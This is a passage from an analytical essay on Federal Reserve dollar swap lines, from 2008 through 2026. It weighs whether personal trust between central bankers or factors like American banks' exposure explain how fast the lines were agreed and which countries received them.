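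The Fed can also decide quickly with very few people. Under the FOMC's rules of January 2010, the Foreign Currency Subcommittee could approve drawings of up to $200 million or 15 percent of the line, whichever was more. For a $30 billion line like Canada's, that limit was $4.5 billion. Larger drawings needed the full committee's approval, but if the committee could not meet in time, the subcommittee could approve them, and if that was impossible too, the chairman could do so alone. Personal trust could therefore still affect a decision in the most urgent cases. But refusing a partner with a standing line would be harder than declining to open a new one, because investors would expect the Fed to lend.

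The nine other partners of 2008 had no such contract. To get dollars in another crisis, their governors would first have to persuade the Fed to give them a line, so knowing someone there could matter more to them than to the five.

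## The lines under new leaders, 2020 to 2026

In November 2009 Nathan Sheets warned the FOMC that in ten years the people who had run the swap lines might all have moved on. When the coronavirus crisis came in March 2020, most of the leaders of 2008 had gone, but the Fed now had five standing lines.

| Central bank | Leader in October 2008 | Leader on 15 March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Ben Bernanke | Jerome Powell |
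| ECB | Jean-Claude Trichet | Christine Lagarde |
| Bank of England | Mervyn King | Mark Carney, on his last day |
| Bank of Japan | Masaaki Shirakawa | Haruhiko Kuroda |
| Swiss National Bank | Jean-Pierre Roth | Thomas Jordan |
| Bank of Canada | Mark Carney | Stephen Poloz |

Carney was the only one of the six who had led a central bank during the 2008 crisis. Andrew Bailey succeeded him the next day.

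### Thirteen days in March

On 2 March 2020 the manager of the Fed's market operations told the FOMC that dollar markets abroad were stable. By the end of the following week, the extra cost of getting dollars through foreign exchange swaps had risen sharply, according to the Federal Reserve's minutes. The committee met by videoconference on Sunday 15 March. The Fed published its 2020 transcripts in January 2026, after the usual delay, according to Axios' *New 2020 transcripts show Fed's pandemic response* (2026).

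Thomas Laubach, a Fed economist, presented two changes to the standing lines. The interest rate would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 percentage points above the overnight index swap rate. Central banks that held weekly dollar auctions would offer 84-day loans alongside the usual one-week loans. On $1 billion borrowed for 84 days, the lower rate saved a bank about $580,000. With the longer loan, the bank also avoided renewing a one-week loan eleven times while markets were in turmoil.

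The Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on March 15, 2020* shows that the changes to the swap lines needed little debate. Powell had authority to approve them himself, and he told the committee near the end of the meeting that he had done so. When he invited comments on the package of lending measures, only Richard Clarida, the vice chairman, responded, with one sentence.

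Earlier in the meeting, James Bullard of the St. Louis Fed had not seen why the Fed should change the price of the lines, since as far as he knew nobody was using them. Nobody answered him directly, but Laubach had already given a reason. The Fed was about to cut its discount window rate, and the staff wanted dollars to cost about the same there as through the swap lines. The price cut therefore followed at least partly from a decision about American banks, and nothing in the transcript suggests that a foreign governor had asked for it as a favour.

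In 2007 the ECB would not accept a swap line unless the Fed also auctioned loans to banks in the United States through the Term Auction Facility. In 2020 the Fed's staff cited the swap lines as a reason not to restart those auctions. Neel Kashkari of the Minneapolis Fed had asked why they had not proposed it, and Laubach answered that foreign banks, the main users of the auctions in the last crisis, might now get their dollars through the swap lines. Kashkari said he had hoped for better arguments, but the Fed did not restart the auctions.

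### Did Powell's standing abroad matter?

Powell had trained as a lawyer and worked in investment banking, so he had no old university friends running other central banks, and some commentators had doubted that he had Bernanke's standing among foreign central bankers. There is little sign that this affected the five standing lines. The FOMC had already chosen the partners, and their contracts were in place. Powell, who joined the committee in 2012, had voted to make the lines permanent.

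Others also lacked long experience in their jobs. Beth Anne Wilson attended the meeting as the new head of the Fed's international finance division, the post Sheets had held in 2008. The Bank of England was changing governors overnight. This turnover would have been a problem that weekend if the lines had depended on friendships between the people in charge.

Contact with other central banks still helped the Fed find out what was happening. Wilson told the committee that her staff had been calling on institutions abroad for "news on the ground", because official statistics were too slow to show the effects of the virus. But the Fed did not need this information to decide which central banks to trust with dollars.

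March 2020 was also an easier case than 2007 because asking for dollars carried little shame. Clarida called the pandemic a truly external shock, several of his colleagues compared it with the attacks of September 2001, and nobody blamed European or Japanese banks for it. Leaders who barely knew each other might have agreed quickly even without a contract. The speed of that weekend's response shows that the standing lines could work under new leaders, but it does not show how long a new line would have taken to negotiate.

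### The same nine partners

Bullard had also recalled that other countries asked for lines during the 2008 crisis. On 19 March, four days after the meeting, the Federal Reserve (2020) announced temporary lines with nine more central banks. According to the Federal Reserve's minutes, the FOMC had approved them unanimously by notation vote, in which members vote in writing without meeting.

The nine were the 2008 partners that had no standing line. The limits, which the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19* (2020) lists, were also familiar.

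| Central banks | Limit in 2008 | Limit in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, Brazil, Mexico, Singapore, South Korea and Sweden | $30 billion each | $60 billion each |
| Denmark, New Zealand and Norway | $15 billion each | $30 billion each |
| Total | $225 billion | $450 billion |

The Fed had doubled every limit. A new study of each country's need for dollars probably would not have produced the same nine countries and the same increase for all of them. Officials seem to have taken the old list and doubled its limits, much as they had raised the limits by formula in September 2008.

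In 2009, Sheets thought the Fed might choose different countries after eight or ten years. When the next crisis came more than ten years later, the Fed chose the same ones.

Personal ties do not explain well why the Fed gave lines to the same nine central banks in 2020. Only one of the nine governors, Sweden's Stefan Ingves, had held the same post in 2008. Guillermo Ortiz and Henrique Meirelles, whose connections may have helped Mexico and Brazil in 2008, had left years before. Economic size does not explain the choice either, since India's economy was larger than Brazil's by 2020 but India still had no Fed line.

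The old list had practical advantages. The New York Fed had dealt with these central banks before and could reuse the contracts, and all of them had repaid. The Fed could also cite the list to explain why it left other countries out. In 2008 Charles Plosser had called the emerging-market lines a slippery slope, and adding a tenth country in 2020 would have raised the question of why the Fed did not add more. If personal ties influenced the choices of 2008, the Fed preserved their influence by copying the list, long after the people involved had left.

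Politics probably ruled out a swap line between the Fed and China's central bank from the start, and a personal friendship between their governors could hardly have changed that. Prospect's *Can the world count on “swaps” between central banks* (2020), published the day before the announcement, named China as the biggest concern because its companies might need hundreds of billions of dollars to refinance their debts. According to the article, the Fed would not want Americans to see it lending dollars to China against Chinese collateral, and Beijing would not want to admit it needed the help.

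Foreign central banks owed the Fed about $449 billion at the peak in late May 2020, compared with more than $580 billion in December 2008. The Bank of Japan owed about half of the 2020 total. *Prospect* had predicted that Asia would need more dollars this time, because European banks had cut back their dollar business after 2008 while Japanese investors had bought large amounts of American assets. The Fed extended the nine temporary lines several times and let them expire at the end of 2021.

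### Dollars for central banks without a line

The US Treasury market was in serious trouble in March 2020. Lorie Logan, who managed the Fed's market operations, told the FOMC that dealers could no longer absorb all the older securities that investors were trying to sell. The sellers included managers of foreign reserves, who wanted cash. The historian Adam Tooze calls the episode the most underrated shock in modern financial history (Tooze 2026, *“Apocalypse Now” in the Treasury Market?*).

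These sales exposed a limit to William Poole's argument that foreign central banks should use their own reserves first. In March 2020 foreign authorities did so while hedge funds and asset managers were also selling, and they made a dangerous situation worse.

The Fed responded on 31 March with the FIMA repo facility, named after the "foreign and international monetary authorities" that keep accounts with it. A repo is a loan backed by securities, which the borrower gets back on repayment. A central bank that holds Treasury securities at the New York Fed can borrow dollars against them for a short time and pass the dollars on to banks at home, without having to sell the securities to investors.

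When Jeffrey Lacker proposed taking US government securities as collateral for the emerging-market lines in 2008, Donald Kohn feared it would signal distrust. But such collateral also reduces the need for trust, because if the borrower defaults, the Fed keeps the securities instead of a currency that has probably collapsed. The Fed can therefore lend to central banks to which it would not give a swap line. Indonesia, which the Fed had turned away in 2008, announced in April 2020 that it could borrow up to $60 billion against such securities.

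The facility is no use to a country that has already run out of reserves. Iceland could have raised very little from it in 2008.

### Argentina and the United Arab Emirates

Until 2025, the main question about dollar swap lines was which countries the Fed would choose. Then the US Treasury began lending dollars for openly political reasons, without needing the Fed's agreement.

In October 2025 the Treasury agreed to a $20 billion swap with Argentina's central bank. The money came from the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which the Treasury secretary can use with the president's approval, so neither the FOMC nor Congress had to vote. The Treasury also bought Argentine pesos in the market. President Donald Trump linked American generosity to the success of his ally Javier Milei, Argentina's president, whose party won a legislative election later that month. Argentina drew about $2.5 billion and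 repaid it by January 2026.

Argentina would have had trouble meeting the tests Fed staff applied to emerging markets in 2008. It had a long history of high inflation and default, and much of the pressure on the peso came from doubts about its own government's policies. Argentina repaid this loan, but that does not show it met those tests.

The personal tie in this case was between presidents rather than central bankers, and it was public. It probably got Argentina the money faster than any process at the Fed would have. It also made the help depend on an election, so a bank deciding whether to lend to an Argentine company had to guess how Argentines would vote and how Trump would react.

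A proposed line for the United Arab Emirates drew similar attention in spring 2026. Yoshimori (2026) uses it in *From Emergency Lifelines to Strategic Levers* to argue that dollar lending has changed from emergency support into a tool for influencing which countries align with the United States. The Emirates are harder to judge than Argentina because they are a rich financial centre with large foreign assets, as Singapore was when it received a line in 2008 that it never used. The Fed could defend a line for the Emirates on the grounds it used then, but the Treasury could offer one on much the same terms to reward an ally, and outsiders might be unable to tell which motive had mattered more.

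### The Treasury secretary's request for Japan

On 31 July 2026 the Treasury and Japan's finance ministry bought yen together, for the first time since 1998. Two days later Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, wrote on social media that the Fed should enlarge its FIMA facility, which lends each borrower up to $60 billion. Japan then announced that it planned to use the facility to pay for further purchases of yen.

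Suppose Japan wants $60 billion to buy yen. If it sells Treasury securities, American investors pay for them, and Japan passes the dollars to whoever is selling yen. The amount of money in the American banking system does not change, but investors have to hold another $60 billion of government debt and will probably demand a higher interest rate. If Japan borrows from the Fed instead, it keeps its securities and the Fed creates $60 billion of new money. The Treasury avoids the higher borrowing costs, but the Fed has to decide whether to offset the extra money.

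*The FIMA Cap and the Fed's Balance Sheet* (Money, Banking and Financial Markets, 2026) objects that a higher limit would give a foreign government short-term control over the size of the Fed's balance sheet. It also notes that the Fed set up the facility to relieve dollar shortages and protect the Treasury market, and apparently never meant it to pay for currency intervention. The standing swap lines exclude that use.

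Bessent had a reasonable argument. Japan owns about $1 trillion of foreign reserves, mostly in Treasury securities, and March 2020 had shown that heavy selling by foreign authorities can disrupt the Treasury market. Protecting that market from forced sales is close to the facility's purpose. But Japan was choosing to support its currency, while the sellers of 2020 were caught in a worldwide rush for cash.

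Bessent's request was unusual, and so was his making it in public. Mark Sobel, a former senior Treasury official, said that secretaries in his day were very reluctant to discuss the Fed's currency operations publicly and would have spoken to the Fed's chairman in private. 金融界's *美日重磅信号！贝森特罕见公开喊话美联储寻求协助捍卫日元 这“极不寻常* (2026), a Chinese version of a Bloomberg story, reports his remarks and adds that the White House was also pressing the Fed not to raise interest rates. The Fed could have refused a private request without a public quarrel. Once Bessent had posted his request, a larger limit could look like obedience even if Fed officials thought it was a good idea.

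Kevin Warsh, who became the Fed's chairman in May 2026, was a Fed governor throughout the 2008 crisis and was willing then to give the Foreign Currency Subcommittee more freedom to open swap lines. That subcommittee would have to approve a higher FIMA limit. The full FOMC can take that power back, so a majority would at least have to tolerate the change.

### Doubts in Europe

European officials had begun to worry before any of this happened. Reuters reported in March 2025 that some central bankers and bank supervisors in Europe were privately asking whether they could still rely on the Fed for dollars under Trump, though they thought it very unlikely that the Fed would refuse them. The government in Washington had changed, and they had doubts even though the contracts had not changed since 2020 and Powell and Lagarde, who had dealt with each other for five years, were both still in office.

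Such doubt can do harm even if the Fed never refuses anyone. Banks that think a trade dispute could close the line have a reason to borrow early, just as they would if the line had a limit. Gillian Tett argued in the *Financial Times* that the response of 2008 had rested on trust in the Fed. She has a good point, since markets calmed partly because people believed the dollars would keep coming. A friendship between two governors is a poor substitute for this trust in an institution, because most of the people who need reassurance know neither governor.

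Others think it is legitimate to use dollar lines for foreign policy. Lending tens of billions of dollars to another country has diplomatic consequences whoever decides it, and voters can remove a president but not a member of the FOMC. The Fed asked the State Department about its four emerging-market partners in 2008. The dispute goes back at least to the 1995 rescue of Mexico, when Alfred Broaddus, president of the Richmond Fed, called the Fed's part in it "a raid on our independence". Wang (2026), in *The Federal Reserve as the World's Unofficial Central Bank*, uses archival evidence to show that over about a century, repeated crises moved these decisions from elected politicians and international organizations to the Fed. By that account, a Treasury secretary who wants a say is trying to recover a power that politicians once had.

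The argument is stronger for lending to Argentina than for the standing lines. A loan to support one government is a political choice, so it makes sense for a politician to answer for it. The standing lines are closer to insurance. They are most valuable when banks can assume the dollars will be available, and a government that attaches new conditions reduces that benefit for everyone, including American borrowers.

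Europe cannot easily replace the Fed as a source of dollars, because in 2010 the euro area's reserves came to only about half of what the ECB had owed the Fed at the 2008 peak. The ECB can do more to reduce the use of dollars over time. Koroes (2026), in *ECB to review swap line framework over coming months*, reported on 20 November 2026 that the bank would reconsider the lines through which it lends euros to other central banks. An official said the ECB was "well aware" that such lines are connected to wider use of the euro abroad. Borrowing in euros is less risky for companies and banks outside the euro area if their own central bank can get euros in a crisis.

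This would not help a German bank that has to repay dollars next week. The ECB would also have to decide, as the Fed did in 2008, which countries to include and how to explain its refusals. China has its own network of swap lines. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Central Bank Currency Swaps Tracker*, updated in October 2026, covers them alongside those of the Fed and the ECB.

### What a contract or a friendship can withstand

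The standing lines remain in place even though everyone who negotiated them has now left. Since March 2020 the Fed, the Bank of Japan, the Swiss National Bank and the Bank of Canada have all changed leaders again. The BIS also has a new general manager, Pablo Hernández de Cos, who spoke in Vienna about crises in times of rapid change (Hernández de Cos (2026), in *The role of central banks in managing financial crises*). A new governor at any of these institutions can look up the price, the procedure and the name of the counterparty in a file.

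The contracts give much less protection against a Fed that does not want to lend. The Fed can refuse a drawing, and the FOMC can close the lines, as it did with most of its standing lines in 1998. But the borrower can keep dollars already lent until the loan falls due. A bank with an 84-day loan would have almost three months to find another source, while one that relied on weekly loans would have a few days.

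The FOMC's membership rules also slow policy changes. The president nominates only seven of its twelve voting members, the governors, and they serve long terms. A president who wanted to cut off the ECB would first need a majority on the committee or a new law from Congress. This gives partner central banks some time, though a determined government could use that time to replace officials.

Unlike a contract, a friend at the Fed could warn a foreign governor that political pressure was building, or suggest a form of request the committee would accept more easily, as Bernanke and Trichet did in 2007. But he has only one vote, and he may be the first person a hostile government replaces. Close ties with the Fed also don't help when the Treasury is the lender, as in Argentina's case.

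Both would probably matter less than the financial harm a refusal would do to the United States. If the Fed cut off Europe or Japan in a crisis, their banks and governments would have to sell American securities, and the Treasury would pay more to borrow. Bessent's request for Japan came from the same concern, so even a government that wants to use dollar lending for its own ends has a reason to keep supplying its largest partners. New Zealand and Denmark cannot count on this, because they have no standing line and their sales of American securities would be too small to concern Washington.

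## How far personal ties explain the speed and the choice of partners

From 2001 to 2020, the Fed took between one day and about four months to agree on a new swap line. The table compares the main cases. "None recorded" means neither the interviews nor the official records describe a friendship with someone at the Fed, though there may have been one.

| Line | Time to agreement | Earlier personal tie | Contract to copy | Who decided | US interest |
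|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECB, September 2001 | 1 day after the attacks | None recorded | Older contracts, mostly closed in 1998 | FOMC | Payments in New York |
| ECB, December 2007 | 118 days after Bernanke first mentioned it | Bernanke and Trichet | 2001 contract | FOMC | Overnight interest rate; forced sales of US securities |
| Switzerland, December 2007 | 123 days after the same date | None recorded | The ECB's terms | FOMC | As for the ECB |
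| Britain, September 2008 | 3 days after Lehman failed | King with Bernanke and Kohn | 2001 line; the ECB's terms | Subcommittee | Overnight interest rate |
| Japan and Canada, September 2008 | 3 days after Lehman failed | Shirakawa's New York posting; none recorded for Canada | The ECB's terms; Canada's 2001 line | Subcommittee | Strain in dollar markets |
| Australia, Denmark, Norway and Sweden, September 2008 | 9 days after Lehman failed | None recorded | The ECB's terms | Subcommittee | Strain in dollar markets |
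| Mexico, October 2008 | About 2 weeks after Ortiz asked | Ortiz with Bernanke and Sheets | Earlier lines, with safeguards added | FOMC | A large neighbour's economy |
| South Korea, October 2008 | Weeks of refusals, then 4 days after the Fed invited a request | None recorded | As for Mexico | FOMC | A large economy; forced sales of US bonds |
| Iceland, 2008 | Refused from April to October | Weak, and worse by the summer | Available | New York Fed gave the answers | Very small |
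| India, 2008 | Refused; date of request unknown | None recorded | Available | Staff left it off their list | US banks' claims there |
| ECB, May 2010 | 1 day after Trichet's call | Bernanke and Trichet | Contract that had expired in February | FOMC | Danger to American banks |
| Nine central banks, March 2020 | 4 days after the FOMC's emergency meeting | Almost none left from 2008 | 2008 contracts | FOMC, by written vote | Dollar and Treasury markets |

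### What changed when the Fed moved faster

The ECB's lines of 2007 and 2010 are the easiest to compare because Bernanke and Trichet led the Fed and the ECB both times. The first line took 118 days to arrange and the second took one. The two men knew each other better by 2010, but they also had a recent contract, and Trichet no longer had to hide that Europe was in trouble.

Bernanke and Trichet were on much the same terms in August 2007 as in December, so their friendship cannot explain why the Fed acted in December and not in September. Over those months, however, dollars became more expensive to borrow, the ECB decided it wanted a line, and the Fed got its auctions ready.

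Friendship doesn't seem to have been a requirement for a swap line. If it had been, lines without a friendship behind them should have been slow or missing. But Canada's line came on the same day as Britain's, and Korea's on the same day as Mexico's. The Fed also agreed nine lines in 2020, after nearly everyone involved in 2008 had left.

The Fed also didn't need a small decision-making body to act quickly, since the full FOMC approved lines within a day in both 2001 and 2010. A recent contract helped, but in 2001 the ECB seems to have drawn its first dollars before the paperwork was complete. In the fast cases, nearly everyone involved agreed there was an emergency, and that agreement was missing in the autumn of 2007. With only a dozen cases, and several conditions often changing together, it is impossible to say how many days each condition saved.

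The table may also understate the effect of friendship because it measures time from a shock or a request. Kohn and King had talked informally about a British line before Lehman failed. If they settled some doubts then, the time saved would not appear in the table.

### Sahasrabuddhe's theory

Sahasrabuddhe's argument became more careful over several years. In her 2022 paper, she wrote that this kind of cooperation "can only emerge" between central bankers who enjoy each other's trust and goodwill. In *Central Bankers in Crisis* (2024), she replaced this condition with a scale of stronger, looser and absent trust.

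*Bankers' Trust* sets out the full theory. In normal times, a lender can judge a borrower by its accounts and credit rating. In a severe crisis, these measures stop working and nobody can estimate the odds of what will happen. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, a term *Bankers' Trust* quotes Kohn using on the FOMC's December 2007 call. Leaders then rely on personal trust, which for Sahasrabuddhe includes a belief in the other person's competence. Those who trust each other reach an agreement privately before involving their institutions.

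The theory predicts that governors with strong ties to the lender will get the best terms, those with looser ties will get a loan with limits, and those without ties will get no loan.

Sahasrabuddhe argues in *Bankers' Trust* that a country's size and its links to American banks decide whether it is a possible partner at all. For a small, poor country, even if trust doubled the chances of a line, "it would be doubling a near-zero probability". She also accepts that central banks can agree a swap based on institutional trust alone. Trust between leaders should therefore matter most for borderline countries. In a December 2025 essay about the book, she made the stronger claim that "trust between central bankers" keeps the financial system from unraveling. That claim is too broad given the limits she sets on the theory in the book.

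Her clearest example comes from 1926. Benjamin Strong of the New York Fed had agreed to lend to Belgium but withdrew when he learned that its central bank was not independent of the government, which the bank's governor, Fernand Hautain, had not told him. After Louis Franck succeeded Hautain in October, Montagu Norman of the Bank of England vouched for Franck, and the loan went ahead. The comparison is useful because the country and the lender stayed the same while the governor changed. But Strong objected partly to the bank's lack of independence, which matters to a lender whoever is governor.

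The theory is hard to apply to the first lines of 2007. Kohn was talking about commercial banks that could not judge the risks they faced. The Fed was not in that position with the ECB, since Sheets told the FOMC that the line carried almost no credit risk. Bernanke did not need to trust Trichet personally to expect repayment. He may have needed to trust him to keep the talks secret and tell the truth about European banks, but that is a narrower claim than the theory.

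The terms of the fourteen swap lines are another test of how much personal ties mattered. The next table counts a friendship only if there is a specific account of it.

| Terms | Friendship with a Fed official on record | No friendship on record |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary terms | ECB, Britain, Japan | Switzerland, Canada, Australia, Denmark, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden |
| Extra safeguards | Mexico | Brazil, Singapore, South Korea |
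| Refused | None | Chile, Dominican Republic, Iceland, India, Indonesia, Peru, Turkey |

All four central banks with a recorded friendship at the Fed got a swap line, as the personal-ties theory predicts. But the terms depended on whether the Fed classed a country as rich or emerging. Norway got ordinary terms without a known friend at the Fed, while Mexico had to accept the safeguards despite Ortiz's friendships there.

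Sahasrabuddhe could answer that many governors in the right-hand column met the Fed's leaders regularly in Basel. That answer is reasonable for Switzerland and Canada, but South Korea is harder to explain. The Fed had turned down Korea, a borderline case, before giving it a line, and there is no record of a friendship between the two countries' central bankers. *Bankers' Trust* focuses on Mexico, discusses Brazil and Singapore more briefly, and does not test the theory on Korea.

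### How the claims compare with the records

Sahasrabuddhe checked her interviews against transcripts and press reports and found "no consequential discrepancies". The main events in her account match the records, including Bernanke's talks with Trichet in 2007 and the calls of May 2010.

Many of the mistakes in *Bankers’ Trust* are small. Besides the wrong amount for New Zealand, it gives the emerging-market lines a term of three months, when they ran for six. It also describes Timothy Geithner as president of the New York Fed "after 2009", although he held that post throughout the crisis and William Dudley had succeeded him by 2010. Its conclusion dates the dissolution of the old standing lines by Alan Greenspan's Fed to 1996, but the FOMC closed them in November 1998. The 2022 paper gives the number of standing lines in 2013 as six, but the Fed announced five.

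Other mistakes affect the argument. *Bankers' Trust* describes rich countries' lines as "unconditional", needing no further approval once the Fed had agreed to them. In fact the Fed kept the right to approve drawings even after it removed the limits on the four largest lines in October 2008. Emerging markets did face stricter terms, but the difference, and therefore the favour shown to friends, was smaller than the book suggests.

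The FOMC transcripts also contradict the book's claim that the banks' internal discussions in 2007 were a formality, and the book takes remarks by King and Richard Fisher out of context.

Fisher's remarks show how hard it is to identify friendship from a transcript. In an earlier article, *Drawing the line*, Sahasrabuddhe (2019) cited Fisher's praise of Ortiz, Mexico's central bank governor, as a sign that Ortiz shared the Fed's views on economic policy. Ortiz favoured inflation targets and open financial markets. The later book uses the same praise as evidence of personal trust, but the praise could also mean that Fisher thought Ortiz was good at his job. *The Politics of Rescuing the World's Financial System* (Broz 2014) summarizes the journalist Neil Irwin's view that Fed officials trusted central bankers who had managed their economies well. An official can form that kind of trust from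 inflation figures, without knowing the governor personally.

### What the people involved can tell us

The book draws on 29 interviews. It names eight of the interviewees: Bernanke, King, Trichet, Shirakawa, Subbarao, Kohn, Tucker and Charlie Bean. The other 21 asked to remain anonymous. Sahasrabuddhe found some of them through snowball sampling, which means asking earlier interviewees whom else to approach. This is often the only way into a closed profession, but people tend to recommend colleagues they know and get on with, so the sample may overrepresent central bankers who think personal contact matters.

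Almost all the interviewees in her 2022 paper came from countries that received lines. Some people in Mexico and Iceland declined or did not reply, and for the book she could not interview the leaders of either country's central bank. She argues that these gaps do little harm, because the lender has to trust the borrower and she did speak to Fed officials. She could learn from them whether they liked Ortiz, but not what he said to them or whether he thought friendship had helped.

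She also thinks her interviewees had reason to play down their influence. The public had criticized central bankers for making huge decisions in secret, and admitting that a deal began with a call between friends could only add to the criticism. This is a good point, especially for officials still in their jobs. But most of the people she interviewed had left office, and a retired governor may enjoy remembering his friendships as decisive in the crisis. Trichet, for example, told her the governors had formed a "collective brain". A retired governor would also remember his own phone calls better than the lawyers' work on the contracts.

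Sahasrabuddhe tried to check people's memories by asking both sides of a negotiation about it. With permission, she told later interviewees what earlier ones had said. Sharing earlier accounts can expose a false claim, but it can also suggest an answer, so matching accounts are not always independent.

The transcripts do not cover private calls or the planning that Fed officials did outside the recorded meetings. *Bankers’ Trust* explains that American open-meeting rules applied when four or more members of the Board of Governors met. Bernanke, Kohn and Kevin Warsh could discuss ideas with Geithner, who was not on the Board, without triggering those rules. Someone who reads only the transcripts will therefore miss the stage at which friendship was most likely to matter. Sahasrabuddhe's best defence of her method is that only the participants can describe that stage.

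Their recollections can establish that a call took place, who made it and whether the conversation was easy, but they are much weaker evidence of what would have happened without the call. The most direct testimony for her theory comes from a former New York Fed official who worked on the emerging-market lines. The official told her there is "absolutely no substitute to interpersonal trust" and that these lines would have been hard to arrange without it. But the official had no experience of arranging them without trust, and the lines of 2020 suggest that an old contract and a borrower's record of repayment did serve as a substitute. Dated phone records and the original requests would be better evidence of how quickly each stage went.

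### American banks, dollar shortages and American interests

Several researchers have tried to explain the Fed's choices without reference to friendship. In *Selective swap arrangements and the global financial crisis* (2010), Joshua Aizenman and Gurnain Pasricha asked why it picked Mexico, Brazil, South Korea and Singapore from among the emerging markets. They found that the most important factor was how much American banks had at stake in a country. If borrowers there could not get dollars, American banks might not get their money back.

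The political scientist Lawrence Broz extended the question to 149 countries and currency areas, counting the euro area as one. He measured each one's share of American banks' foreign claims in December 2007, before the Fed opened most of its lines. A handful of large banks held 93 percent of those claims. His simplest equation has this form:

probability of a line = Φ(a + b × exposure)

Exposure stands for the American banks' claims, and Φ converts any number into a probability. Broz estimated a at −2.202 and found that b was positive. For a country where American banks had no claims, the probability is therefore Φ(−2.202), or about 1.4 percent.

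This gives a way to quantify Sahasrabuddhe's point about small countries. If a friendship doubled a country's chances of getting a swap line, a country that started at 1.4 percent would still have only a 2.8 percent chance, while one that started at 40 percent would have an 80 percent chance. Her theory and Broz's can therefore both be right, if bank exposure decided which countries had a realistic chance and friendship helped a few of them get a line.

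Broz writes that exposure alone accounts for 59 percent of the variation. More exactly, an equation using only exposure fits the data much better than one that gives every country the same chance of a swap line. In a fuller version, the estimated probability of a swap line rises from 13 percent where American banks had $1 billion of claims to 57 percent where they had $41 billion. The increase is large, but a 57 percent chance still leaves a lot unexplained. This version also estimates eight numbers from only 33 economies, so a few unusual countries could change the result.

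Broz found that countries with high inflation or large reserves were less likely to have a swap line, while trade with the United States made no clear difference. The finding on reserves fits William Poole's argument that central banks should use their own dollars first. But Broz could not tell whether the Fed had refused countries with large reserves or they had never asked.

Only 21 central banks are known to have asked for a line, and 14 got one. The other 128 in Broz's study may have had no interest, so the study partly explains which countries needed a swap line rather than how the Fed chose among those that asked. Broz also did not measure how well central bankers knew each other. Governors from countries where American banks lend heavily probably meet Fed officials more often, so the effect of bank exposure could partly reflect personal ties. Trust is hard to measure, but a researcher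 could at least add the number of months each governor had been in office.

Bank exposure also fails to explain some of the choices. Sahasrabuddhe found that American banks had low exposure to Switzerland, the Scandinavian countries and New Zealand, which all got lines. India did not get one, although American banks had at least roughly as much at stake there as in Brazil, which did. She also describes exposure to Mexico as low. That is surprising, because Citigroup owned Banamex, one of Mexico's largest banks, and it is hard to reconcile with Aizenman and Pasricha's result.

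Allen and Moessner's explanation, that the Fed helped countries whose banks were short of dollars, has different exceptions. Chile, Iceland, India and Turkey had some of the largest shortages but got no line from the Fed. Canada, New Zealand, Brazil and Singapore got lines in 2008 and never drew on them. Broz tested the same measure of shortages in two equations, and it had a clear effect in only one. The largest shortage was Britain's, at $153.6 billion, but these figures are for December 2008. By then all fourteen lines were open and foreign central banks had already borrowed more than $500 billion, so the lines may have changed the size of the shortages.

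Another political scientist, Daniel McDowell, argued that the Fed opened the swap lines to defend the American financial system. According to Sahasrabuddhe's summary, he stressed the danger that trouble abroad would spread to the United States and that American banks with large foreign dealings would default. This agrees with what Fed officials told each other in private and explains the largest lines very well, but it is less useful for borderline countries. Trouble in either Brazil or India could have hurt American banks, so a general wish to protect them does not explain why the Fed chose Brazil and not India.

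Sahasrabuddhe's 2019 article offered a political explanation for the Fed's choice of partners. She argued that the Fed preferred countries that let money move freely across their borders, and supported the claim with a statistical test. Among emerging markets, she argued, it chose those that had gained influence in international bodies and did not want to overturn the American-led system. This fits the exclusion of India, which kept capital controls and wanted major reforms, and of Chile, which had a free trade agreement with the United States but little influence in those bodies. But with three conditions and only a few borderline countries, it is easy to find a reason for every decision afterwards.

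Bank exposure and the need for dollars therefore explain most of the choice of partners, and each explains some cases that the other does not. American banks had lent little to Switzerland, for example, but Switzerland needed a lot of dollars. The hardest difference to explain is why Brazil received a swap line and India did not. If friendship changed any decision, it was most likely this one, but the evidence for Brazil is only a guess about Meirelles's connections on Wall Street.

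### If someone else had chaired the Fed

Several of Sahasrabuddhe's interviewees thought the Fed would have acted differently under another chairman, and some imagined Sheila Bair in the job. Bair headed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits. She distrusted large banks and worried that rescues would encourage them to take more risks. *Bankers' Trust* suggests that Bair and King might have produced a very different response, though Sahasrabuddhe is clear that this is conjecture.

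The book also cites Kohn's view that Paul Volcker, the Fed's chairman in the 1980s, would have been more sceptical of the new financial products of the 1990s and 2000s. But someone sceptical of those products could still lend dollars freely in a panic.

A Fed chair like Bair might well have delayed the first swap line, which depended on the loan auctions that Bernanke had to defend against sceptics on the FOMC. If the chair had agreed with the sceptics, there might have been no auctions in December 2007 and therefore no swap line.

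She would have been much less likely to refuse after Lehman failed. King had shared her worries in 2007, but he accepted a line within three days of Lehman's failure. Greenspan was chairman both when the Fed closed most of its standing lines in 1998 and when it opened new ones in 2001. Powell, who had different training and fewer old friends abroad, expanded the lines in 2020. People with different beliefs about banks have tended to make the same decision once the danger to American markets was obvious.

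This thought experiment is about a leader's beliefs, not friendships. Bair could have known Trichet for thirty years and still thought that lending to euro-area banks was a mistake. Bernanke's study of the Great Depression probably did more than his acquaintance with Trichet to make him want a swap line. An interviewee may be right that Bernanke made the difference, but that doesn't show that his personal ties did.

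### What acquaintance probably saved

Any estimate of how many days personal ties saved is a judgement, but the cases set some limits. Bernanke and Trichet had worked out a joint plan by 18 September 2007, 39 days after Bernanke first mentioned a swap. If two strangers had needed another month, they would have finished in mid-October. The Fed did not vote until 6 December, so the ECB would still have received its dollars on the same day as it did.

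Trust may have saved time on 6 December, when the ECB made its request, the FOMC voted and Bernanke replied to Trichet, all within hours. The FOMC approved the Swiss line five days later, at its next scheduled meeting, with no record of a friendship behind it. Five days is therefore a reasonable upper limit on the time that personal ties saved the ECB that month.

In September 2008 Britain got its swap line six days before the Scandinavian countries and Australia. Friendship saved Britain six days at most, and no time at all if the better comparison is Canada, which got its line the same day as Britain. In May 2010 Trichet's call may have saved a day or two, although Fed officials were probably already at the BIS that weekend and could have received a request there.

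For central banks that could expect a swap line anyway, acquaintance probably saved no more than about a week. A week could matter a great deal to a commercial bank that had to renew its dollar borrowing every seven days. Acquaintance may have saved more time when there was no contract to copy. In 1962 Coombs and Koszul worked out the basic design of the Fed's first swap line in a conversation in a Paris apartment. Without their friendship, the two central banks might have taken months to find it.

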